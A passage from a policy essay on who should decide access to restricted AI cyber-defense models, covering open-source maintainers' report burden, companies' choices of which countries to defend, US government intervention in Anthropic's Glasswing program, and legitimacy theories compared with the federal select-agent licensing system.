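| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 | 240 | 1.000 |
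| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −0.406 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 | 10 | 0.563 |
| Contributors' organizations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Changes per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Releases in a year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 | 3 | 0.081 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 | 5 | 0.105 |
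| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 | 50 | 0.599 |
| **Total** | 8.5 | | | 8.42 | | 2.60 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.991** | | **0.306** |

The library would score about 0.31 whether it was in one product or in a billion phones, because no signal counts installations. The last signal comes closest, counting how often programmers mention the project in the notes they attach to their changes. A manufacturer that copied the library into its own code ten years ago has no reason to mention it again. The formula also subtracts points for a year with little activity, though a library that reads a fixed file format may have nothing left to change.

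An earlier ranking, the 2015 census, used a different formula and gave xz-utils 6 points out of 13, putting it in row 254 nine years before the back door. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *The mismeasure of open source* that later rankings use much the same signals and have most of the same blind spots. Old system libraries often lose points on several signals at once because they are hosted outside GitHub, distributed by copying and funded through someone's salary. GitHub's interface shows a few hundred contributors to curl, while the project's own list has more than 3,600. Some projects never get a score because they are filtered out before scoring. The 2015 census omitted sudo, which controls administrator rights on most Linux machines, and OpenSSF's published lists cover only GitHub projects.

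The score leaves room for judgment too. OpenSSF (2023) explains that users can change the weights, and doubling the weight on contributors would favor large corporate projects. According to *LF Open Source Index*, the Linux Foundation uses the score to choose outside projects for its public index but automatically includes every project it hosts. The example on the same page omits the negative weight when adding the weights, so it divides by 9.5 instead of 8.5 and reports 0.841 instead of 0.941. That mistake wouldn't change the order of projects, but it could push one below a cutoff.

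Alpha-Omega combines the score with expert opinion and a Harvard census of open-source use, which seems right. Anyone choosing projects for early access could also ask distributors and device makers which components they ship. The score can help find busy projects that nobody nominated, but a low score shouldn't count against an applicant.

### Reports nobody asked for

Maintainers were struggling with AI-written reports before Mythos. In 2025 and early 2026, people sent curl so many plausible-looking reports of imaginary flaws that the project stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1. From March, curl received more reports, and they were better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that about 15 or 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities and many others described ordinary bugs. Stenberg also ran an unscientific poll on the social network Mastodon, where people from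 more than two dozen other projects, including major ones such as the Linux kernel, Python and git, said they had seen the same trend.

A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one, because someone has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find which version introduced the flaw, draft a public notice and agree on all this with the person who found it. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he might soon have to cut them. In June the project announced that it would not process vulnerability reports in July. Paying customers could apparently still get help, according to a participant in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026).

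Anthropic's figures show the same backlog on a larger scale. According to a security mailing list post (Openwall, 2026), by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The number of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* listed the dashboard's count, then 421, among the discrepancies it had found in Anthropic's data.

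Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were badly short of time and that some had asked it to slow down. It also sent some findings that no person had checked, explaining that maintainers had requested them. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one reason for doing so. By then, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out without independent review, with a warning that they might include false positives, leaving maintainers to check them.

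Nobody needs permission to scan open-source code, so maintainers can't stop defenders or attackers from scanning it. Maintainers can reasonably expect to control how many reports they receive and what condition the reports are in. Under the 90-day disclosure convention that Anthropic follows, a flaw may become public before a volunteer has found time to fix it, although the volunteer never agreed to the deadline.

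Anthropic now also offers OSS-Scanner, a scanning service that projects choose to join. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October, and the first automated email arrived on November 5. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that eleven of the reported bugs were still open and were so trivial that curl might reconsider taking part. A project can leave this service without blocking urgent reports, which makes it a better model of consent than unsolicited scanning.

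### Maintainers or outsiders

The strongest reason to give maintainers the model is that they know what their code is meant to do. A scan that someone ran for Stenberg listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. His team took a few hours to reduce them to one, of low severity, while an outsider could have spent days defending all five. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

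People who own their code also fix it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security scanner, users patched more than 2,100 flaws using a model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A HAProxy developer, commenting under Stenberg's April post, said open-source teams benefit too, because they can now find old bugs before attackers do and avoid rushed releases later.

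But access doesn't give a volunteer more time. Stenberg thought it mattered little who ran the scan, because he had no time to experiment with the model. A lone maintainer's laptop is also easier to break into than a bank's network, and an attacker who took over the maintainer's account could use a powerful model and publish new versions of the software.

Outsiders can cover far more projects, and some of them have money. But finding a flaw now takes little effort, while maintainers still do most of the work that follows. Some of that work is wasted. VulnCheck found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Whoever grants early access could require outsiders to check each flaw against the latest version and send a tested fix with the report. Someone on the project would still have to review the fix, but that is less work than writing one. Kroah-Hartman,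 who was skeptical at first, has called some AI-written patches "pretty good", according to Zemlin.

Distributors' security teams are probably the best outsiders to run the model for open-source projects. They already write fixes for other people's code, ship them to customers and know many of the maintainers. Foundations could nominate projects and confirm who maintains them, as long as maintainers without a foundation can still apply directly. A project with paid staff, such as Firefox, can run the model itself.

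Whoever runs it, the maintainers should set the pace of reports. A project might accept five a week, the most serious first. The remaining flaws would stay unfixed for longer, and someone with a similar model could find them in the meantime. But sending all the reports at once wouldn't get the flaws fixed any sooner, and the maintainers might miss the dangerous ones.

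## When companies choose which countries to defend

A fix to curl reaches users in Kyiv and Moscow on the same day, but access to a cyber model goes only to the defenders its developer picks. In picking them, the developer also picks countries, even if it doesn't intend to. Technology companies were making such choices before Mythos, most visibly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### Microsoft, the volunteers and Starlink

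Hours before the invasion, Microsoft's security staff found new data-destroying software on Ukrainian networks. By the company's account, they alerted the Ukrainian government and, within three hours, updated Microsoft's antivirus to detect the software. Four days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government or a country, and was coordinating with Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, NATO and the United Nations. He also called the invasion unlawful, so he was not claiming to be neutral.

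The larger job was moving the Ukrainian government's data. Until a week before the invasion, Ukrainian law required most of it to stay on servers inside the country, where missiles could hit it. Parliament changed the law, and Microsoft and other cloud companies helped copy the data abroad. Microsoft, which sells these services, valued its help at more than $400 million by the end of 2022. Some security researchers complained that the company gave too little evidence for its claim that Russia coordinated hacking with missile strikes.

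Smaller companies had no such relationship with Kyiv. In March 2022 Greg Rattray, a former security chief at JPMorgan, organized some of them into the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, and CRDF Global, an American nonprofit, handled administration. Members donated software licenses, threat intelligence and training. Like people running an access list, the volunteers had to find out what Ukrainian organizations needed and which ones they could trust with it.

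The hardest dispute concerned Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army came to depend on. In September 2023 the Washington Post published an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction and explained that the policy was older than the attack, but the Ukrainians hadn't known about it.

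Near Crimea, Musk refused to extend Starlink service rather than cutting off existing service. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered a cut in coverage elsewhere, during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive in the Kherson region, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk, a private businessman, made the Crimea decision based on his own guess about how Russia would react. His guess may have been right, but the Ukrainians seem to have learned of the policy in the middle of an operation. Musk later added that US sanctions barred Starlink from serving occupied Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch it on. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the terms.

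### Ending a service

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On September 25 the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft does not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

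Microsoft's investigators did not read the unit's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. They worked from business records such as accounts and emails. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. An AI developer that keeps no data on some of its defenders might also have to learn of misuse from the press.

Smith also said Microsoft would go on protecting Israel against cyberattacks. That is sensible, because a country's hospitals need secure networks whatever its intelligence services are doing. But the withdrawal may have achieved little. The Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved the recordings out and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud.

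### The countries Anthropic and OpenAI reached

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it said that most of the new members also provided critical infrastructure outside their home countries, and that it meant to extend its reach much further. It didn't name the countries. According to Business Today, the Financial Times named fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. TechCrunch described them as "friendly to the U.S.", according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. All but India and Switzerland are NATO members or formally designated major non-NATO allies.

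No country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East appears on the list, and neither does Ukraine. The list is incomplete, and a fix made in Sweden also helps people in Senegal who use the same software. But the size test works against smaller countries. Only about sixteen countries have more than 100 million people, and India and Japan are the only ones among the fourteen on the list. A company in a smaller country has to affect people abroad to reach that number.

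Compromised software from a small country can still do a lot of damage. In 2017 Russian military hackers planted a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting package that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. M.E.Doc had fewer than 100 million users, but NotPetya spread through their networks to multinational companies, and the White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

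Financial services in poorer countries have a similar problem. FinDev Gateway (2026) doubted whether Glasswing's protection would extend to microfinance lenders and mobile money operators that serve low-income people. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argued that what matters is who gets early warning, and that many countries must deal with the effects of decisions made by coalitions they never joined.

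OpenAI also began with allies. UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government* reports that in the spring the company gave closed briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies and to governments in the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, then wrote to the European Commission and EU member states offering support. Payment Expert (2026) linked his letter to European banks' fear that they lacked the defensive insight American banks were getting from Mythos. Another developer's restrictions on Mythos had given OpenAI an opportunity to win customers.

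On September 23 OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to give the government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that "Ukraine is already on the front line, and its defenders need support now". Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, cited a BBC report that the access was free and included GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks earlier, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI had promised its $1 billion in subsidies to defenders abroad as well as in the United States.

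Ukraine's need is hard to dispute, since its national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, power companies and telecoms. But OpenAI has published no rule for choosing countries, and Sudan and Myanmar are also at war and have hospitals to protect. Besides its need, Ukraine had a capable digital ministry, a consul in San Francisco who took part in the announcement, and the sympathy of most of OpenAI's customers.

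In an account of its European work published on November 17, OpenAI wrote that the ministry was already using Daybreak. It also wrote that NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month on the company's models. That raw count is a poor measure of how many flaws NATO fixed, because AI agents reread the same files many times as they work.

### A Korean partner and a phone call from Washington

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Glasswing in June. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged links to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to a Wired report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The government had not threatened export controls at that point.

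White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic first submitted 111 names, which the government approved. Anthropic then admitted about 50 more organizations without promptly telling the government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미 정부, 미토스 사전사용 명단서 ‘중국 연계 의혹’ 한국 통신사 확인해*, which also cites the Post, adds that Anthropic withheld the additional names for days and that officials found the Korean carrier among them. The officials were anonymous and had a reason to blame Anthropic for the shutdown that followed. If they were right, Washington was approving Glasswing members before it took formal power to do so.

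The published evidence against SK Telecom is thin. The company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. In 2009 it sold its stake of about 6.6 percent in the state-owned carrier China Unicom, though the two still have a small joint venture. Tom's Hardware traces the concern to the parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, received Mythos in the same expansion, and no report mentions an objection to it. An objection based on the parent's business in China should apply to both companies. Officials may have had secret intelligence about SK Telecom. The company denies any ties to China.

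Anthropic's own ownership rule did not exclude SK Telecom. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to sell to companies majority-owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve. SK Telecom had also invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Days after the revocation, Anthropic signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom as a local partner. Anthropic evidently did not share Washington's view of the carrier, or at least did not want to lose it.

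### Europe's complaint

As early as April, officials and bankers outside the United States worried that Americans would get more information about Mythos than they would, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, discussed access for all institutions, Retail Banker International reported. The worldwide license requirement of June 12 shifted the concern from unequal treatment to dependence.

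Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Denmark's digitalization minister, Christina Egelund, put some of the blame on Europeans. "We have rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves," she said in Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, called technology that can be used only with permission "a dependency" and proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismissed his proposal as unrealistic.

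The action plan that the Commission published on July 7 also acknowledged that companies outside the EU build most advanced models and that opaque processes often determine who can use them, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). In *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Europe was excluding American firms from sensitive cloud work.

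Washington lifted the controls at the end of June, but the argument continued into the autumn. In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief shutoff was increasing Europe's desire for its own AI. At the end of November, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter foreign concerns about a US data access law. This was presumably the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities with a warrant or other legal order demand data from US companies even if it is stored abroad. A European ministry that scans its systems with an American model might reasonably ask who could obtain the list of vulnerabilities it found.

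### May a company take sides?

In most markets a company can choose its customers, and sanctions law sometimes requires it to refuse some. That freedom was useful in Ukraine, because Microsoft could act in hours when a government would have needed weeks to agree on a program. The case for letting companies choose weakens when there are few sellers. American law has long required railroads and telegraph companies to serve all comers on reasonable terms, partly because a town with one railroad had no alternative. A ministry looking for the best cyber model has two or three suppliers, all American.

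As critics point out, nobody elected Musk or the chief executives of the AI developers, but giving the choice to the US government solves only part of the problem. Americans can vote out a president who leaves out an ally, while people in Nairobi or Copenhagen have no vote over the company or the president. They need published criteria that their own governments can dispute.

A company that helps one side in a war can also endanger itself and its customers. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian's act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it is likely to cause military or comparable harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against another. Helping hackers break into an enemy's military network could meet all three conditions, while repairing a hospital's records system does not meet the first. A data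 center that serves both hospitals and an army is a harder case, because its military use can make it a lawful target. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine might become legitimate targets for retaliation.

OpenAI's decision to support only civilian infrastructure therefore matters legally, but Russian officials may ignore it. Even ynet, a sympathetic outlet, blurred the distinction between civilian and military help with its headline *OpenAI מצטרפת למלחמה* ("OpenAI joins the war"). Russian intelligence also has an obvious reason to break into the ministry's Daybreak account, regardless of the legal distinction.

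Neutrality has precedents in communications. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state that restricts warring countries' use of telegraph cables must treat both sides alike and ensure that private cable owners do the same. ICANN took a similar position when it refused to disconnect Russian domains. It runs a system that everyone shares, so favoring one side would damage it for all. An AI developer can't be neutral in that way. It has to vet each user of a cyber model, and refusing both Ukraine and Russia would hurt Ukraine's defenders most, since Russian hackers have other tools. Vetting doesn't give the developer full control either. According to ynet, Anthropic has claimed that Russian developers used Claude to write software for attack drones.

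### The Tech Accord as a standard

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their users and customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive, and not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses. OpenAI did not sign that year, and Anthropic did not exist yet. The promise is still a fair standard for judging both companies, because their partners made it.

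Microsoft's early work in Ukraine kept the promise to protect existing users. Its suspension of new sales in Russia in March 2022 did not obviously break that promise, which does not require companies to sell to everyone. The two companies' use of Mythos is also consistent with it, as long as their fixes go to customers in every country.

Access lists meet the standard less well. A hospital in Kenya may use the same Anthropic products as one in Belgium, yet the June expansion apparently offered Mythos to defenders in only one of those countries. The program that opened in October is better because organizations can apply without waiting for an invitation, though presumably only where Anthropic sells its products. The second promise raises a question about OpenAI's support for NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, which attacked nobody but trained people for work that can include attacks.

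Nobody enforces the accord, and a developer couldn't give a cyber model to everyone without also giving it to attackers. The developer could still keep a version of the promise by restricting the model while giving warnings and fixes to every affected country at the same time.

### Why a home government can overrule the company

A developer's home government can reach its executives, most of its staff and its bank accounts. Officials can threaten fines or prosecution, or withhold contracts, so they seldom need to use their legal powers. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom after a request. Musk refused a request from Ukraine but said he would have obeyed one from a US president.

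A foreign customer's contract offers little protection against this. Even Legion LegalTech, an American customer, lost access to Fable 5 despite its contract. Buying from a second American developer doesn't help much either, since the administration was holding back OpenAI's new model during the same weeks.

### What other countries can do

Some European researchers want the EU to build its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning a joint European investment like the one that produced a rival to Boeing. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral, France's leading AI company, has fallen far behind, and that Europe lacks large data centers and enough electricity to run them. Even a successful program would take years.

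Open models are available now, and EU agencies have been testing Chinese ones. The Decoder warned that the Chinese models would replace one dependency with another, but a ministry that has downloaded a model depends on its maker only for the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen cautioned, however, that companies may stop publishing open models.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. Europe has some leverage because American developers count on its revenue to pay for training. But Europe needs a promise from Washington, whose orders override the developers' contracts. A modest promise would be a notice period, like the roughly three months that Kaspersky's American customers had before their updates stopped. Glasswing's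 foreign members got no notice in June 2026, although they were supposed to be allies' defenders. Unless the model itself were the danger, Washington would give up little by agreeing to let hospitals and power companies in allied countries keep access for 90 days after any new restriction.

Countries without such leverage can still ask for findings. Anthropic's terms now let Glasswing members warn outsiders, so a central bank in Africa could ask a member with the same banking software to share what it finds. A national response team could also apply for access itself, as India's did, and scan local programs like M.E.Doc that no foreign company has a reason to examine.

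This route fails when American policy is hostile to the supplier. In 2015 Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecom company, moved M-Pesa, the mobile money service most Kenyan adults use, to a platform built by Huawei, a Chinese company the US government has spent years trying to isolate. An American developer is very unlikely to give Huawei a cyber model, so any search for flaws in the platform would depend on Safaricom's own rights to test it.

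## What could give a decider the right to decide

In June 2026 Anthropic had the power to cut off SK Telecom, and the White House had enough influence to get it done, but neither fact shows that they had the right to do it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, whether or not people believe it has that right. Project Glasswing could therefore have the support of every bank on its list and still have no right to choose them.

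A decider's legitimacy, or right to decide, matters most to the organizations it refuses. A hospital refused by a legitimate decider has a reason to respect the refusal even if it disagrees, and shouldn't, for example, borrow another organization's account. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy requires less than perfect justice, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress toward it. A decider can therefore make some bad choices and still be legitimate, and its critics should try to reform it instead of ignoring it.

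### Law and consent

The simplest claim to a right to decide is that the law grants it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Under that rule, voters can find out who gave an official a power and elect people who will take it away.

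Executive Order 14409 doesn't cite a statute, and courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no statutory basis, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The government needs less legal backing to choose trusted partners because the program is formally voluntary. A developer needs very little, since companies can generally choose their customers.

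Law alone is a weak basis for a right to decide, though. China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities are valid Chinese law, but few foreign researchers would accept that they give Chinese ministries a right to know about unpatched flaws. Buchanan and Keohane object more generally that a state without legitimacy cannot give legitimacy to others. They add that even in a democracy, officials have so much discretion that voters' influence on a decision may be merely nominal. Voters in 2024, for instance, did not choose the organizations in Annex A.

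John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. On this view, applicants should accept Anthropic's rules because they agree to them when they join. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about weak countries that have no workable alternative to joining the World Trade Organization. A ministry that must choose among two or three American suppliers isn't much freer than those countries.

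The developers' own consent to the government's role is also doubtful, since OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol just after the government forced its main rival offline. Just Security suspects that leading firms cooperated willingly, because a partnership with the White House could protect them from competitors. In either case, the developers can't consent on behalf of the people who run unrepaired software.

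### Participation, results and fair process

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, studied a similar problem in the European Union, whose institutions are distant from voters. In *Governing in Europe* (1999) he separated legitimacy that comes from participation, when decisions reflect what people want, from legitimacy that comes from results, when decisions serve their common interests. He thought the first kind required a strong shared identity, since a minority accepts losing a vote only if it trusts the majority, while the second required only some lasting common interests.

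Developers mostly base their claim to decide on results. Anthropic can point to the flaws its partners found, and everyone who uses a program benefits when its maker fixes a flaw in it. This is a decent argument for releasing a model in stages but a weaker one for any particular list of recipients, because applicants competing for 150 places have different interests. Someone also has to judge the results, which is hard without full figures on repairs.

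Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, argued in 2013 that Scharpf had left out what happens between hearing the public and delivering results. She called this "throughput" and judged it by competence, accountability, openness and whether interested groups are heard. In her view, good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation can make up for poor results, but good procedure can't replace either and bad procedure can discredit both. If officials secretly picked the best 100 organizations, the public would still have reason to suspect favoritism.

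The main objection to relying on procedure is that it can be a formality. A decider could consult widely, publish its rules, send polite refusals, and still turn away every applicant without a Washington office.

### Knowing better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person normally has authority over others if they would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgment.

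Suppose 200 hospitals use the same records software, and one place on an access list is free. Each hospital would ask for the place, although all of them would be safer if the software's maker had it. A decider who gives the place to the maker acts on the hospitals' own reasons better than they would themselves. Raz's argument gives much weaker support for the decider's authority over a security firm that loses a contract because its rival got in.

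Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objected that knowing better gives someone a claim to be heard, but no right to command. An accountant may know how much a client should save, and the client would be foolish to ignore her, but she can't order him to save it. Similarly, Anthropic's knowledge of Mythos makes its advice valuable but doesn't settle who should decide. Applicants also need some evidence that the decider knows better, which they can't get from a secret list.

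### Criticism and accountability

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but most of it fits an access program. Under the standard, an institution must not persist in serious injustices, chiefly violations of human rights. It must do more good than any practical alternative and must not depart grossly from its stated procedures and goals. It must give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democratic states.

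By this standard, a right to decide can expire. In April 2026 no public body could have picked 50 organizations as quickly as Anthropic did, so Anthropic's claim was fairly strong. That claim weakens as other bodies become able to do the same work. The government can't meet the requirement for stated procedures while the rules for its list stay secret.

The weakness of this standard is that it relies on outside critics, who may be wrong or have interests of their own. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes how Greenpeace accused Shell in 1995 of planning to sink a drilling rig with 5,000 tons of oil aboard. After a media campaign that badly hurt Shell's reputation, Greenpeace admitted that its figure was far too high. VulnCheck, the harshest auditor of Glasswing, sells security services, so it may have a commercial interest in its criticism.

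Grant and Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it, and penalize them if they didn't. They distinguish a participation view, in which power-holders answer to everyone their decisions affect, from a delegation view, in which they answer to whoever gave them the power. The two sides in a dispute often assume different views. A Commerce Department official who testifies to Congress answers to the body that gave him his powers, while a hospital left off Annex A thinks he should also answer to the hospital.

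A company answers mainly to customers and public opinion. Grant and Keohane argue that shareholders do little to help outsiders, because they seldom object to conduct that benefits the company at other people's expense. Critics can more easily damage the reputation of a well-known company, which gives them some influence over OpenAI and Anthropic. But accountability requires the power to impose penalties, which small or poor countries usually lack.

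### Who deserves a say

The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if everyone affected by a decision deserved an equal vote on it, almost the whole world would vote on almost everything. A flaw in Windows, for example, affects nearly every country. Giving each group a say that fits its stake is more practical.

Applicants have the most direct stake and know facts that the decider may have wrong, so they deserve reasons for the decision and a chance to have it reconsidered. Rivals lose business when a competitor gets access, but they have a motive to object to every competitor. Rivals should be able to comment on the rules and challenge their own refusals, but not vote on anyone else's application.

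Users of unrepaired software are the largest group and the hardest to consult. A patient, for example, doesn't know which program stores her records. Consumer groups and health regulators could comment on the criteria on her behalf if the decider published figures on the repair of software flaws as well as their discovery.

Foreign publics have a similar stake but no vote. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic governments tend to disregard foreigners' legitimate interests because they answer to their own citizens. A foreign CERT could nominate defenders and challenge criteria that exclude its whole country.

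An organization can have a say in the decision without having a claim to the model. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution must do something merely because it can and nobody else will. Being able to help every hospital doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to do so.

### How the United States licenses people to keep anthrax

The federal government already decides who may have access to certain germs that can be used to protect people or kill them. Congress passed a law on transfers of such germs in 1996, a year after an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended the controls to possession. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture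 enforce the act through the Federal Select Agent Program.

The agencies publish a list of more than 60 organisms and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and plague, and must review it at least every two years. A laboratory that wants to keep one applies for registration, naming a responsible official, the agents it will hold, the rooms it will hold them in, and the people who will handle them. Registration lasts at most three years.

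Everyone who needs access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks them against grounds for denial that Congress wrote into law. These include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and suspected involvement with terrorists. The FBI reports its findings, and the health or agriculture department grants or denies access. Inspectors visit before registration and can return without notice. Violations can lead to suspension, fines or prosecution.

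A laboratory has 30 days to appeal a refusal, and an individual has 180. Officials can consider evidence in the appeal without showing it to the applicant if disclosure could endanger national security or an investigation. The applicant can then go to court, where a judge can also read the secret evidence. The law keeps laboratories' names and holdings confidential, but the program publishes annual statistics.

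The program has also failed badly. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax that its staff thought they had killed. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticized the program's lack of independence, because the CDC and the Agriculture Department also run laboratories that it regulates. Agriculture Department inspectors had taken the lead at CDC laboratories to reduce this conflict. The NSA has a similar conflict if it helps choose defenders while using the same models itself.

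### What carries over to AI models

The program's treatment of secrecy is the part the White House could best adopt. It makes its rules public, keeps names confidential, reports annual figures and allows appeals that can include classified evidence. With the same approach, the White House could protect the identities of its trusted partners without hiding the criteria.

The division of work would also transfer to AI access. The FBI searches for disqualifying facts, and a different department decides. The FBI could probably check many more people, since its system for gun purchases processes more than 20 million checks a year, most of them in minutes. Inspections would be harder to expand. The program oversees a little over 200 laboratories, while Anthropic foresees hundreds of thousands of users.

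An AI developer needs fewer inspections, however, because it can supervise most defenders remotely. Mythos stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, whereas a laboratory keeps anthrax in its own freezer.

The larger difference is that every laboratory that qualifies can register with the Select Agent Program, so officials never have to rank a university above a drug company. The program's rules would help a decider screen out dangerous applicants, but not choose who should go first when 1,000 safe applicants want 150 places.

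The program's schedule is also too slow for a head start of 6 to 12 months, but its exceptions are a better model. In a public health emergency, the department can exempt a laboratory from the rules for 30 days and extend the exemption once. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample doesn't need to register if it reports the finding and transfers or destroys the sample within seven days. A decider could similarly give a power company under attack a few weeks of supervised access and complete the checks during that time.

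### The four deciders compared

| Standard | AI developers | US government | Industry bodies | National CERTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Ordinary freedom to choose customers | Disputed export powers; no statute on partners | Members' agreement, within antitrust law | Often a public mandate, but not for AI access |
| Consent | Applicants accept the terms, with few alternatives | Developers agree under pressure | Strong, but only among members | Mostly voluntary cooperation |
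| Participation | No formal role for outsiders | Elections, for citizens only | Members, especially large ones | Indirect, through a minister |
| Results | Many flaws found, few known fixes | Not public | Good at sharing warnings; untested at choosing | Good at coordinating repairs; untested at choosing |
| Fair process | Public rules; no promised reasons or outside appeal | Secret rules; no appeal | Depends on the body's own rules | Varies by country |
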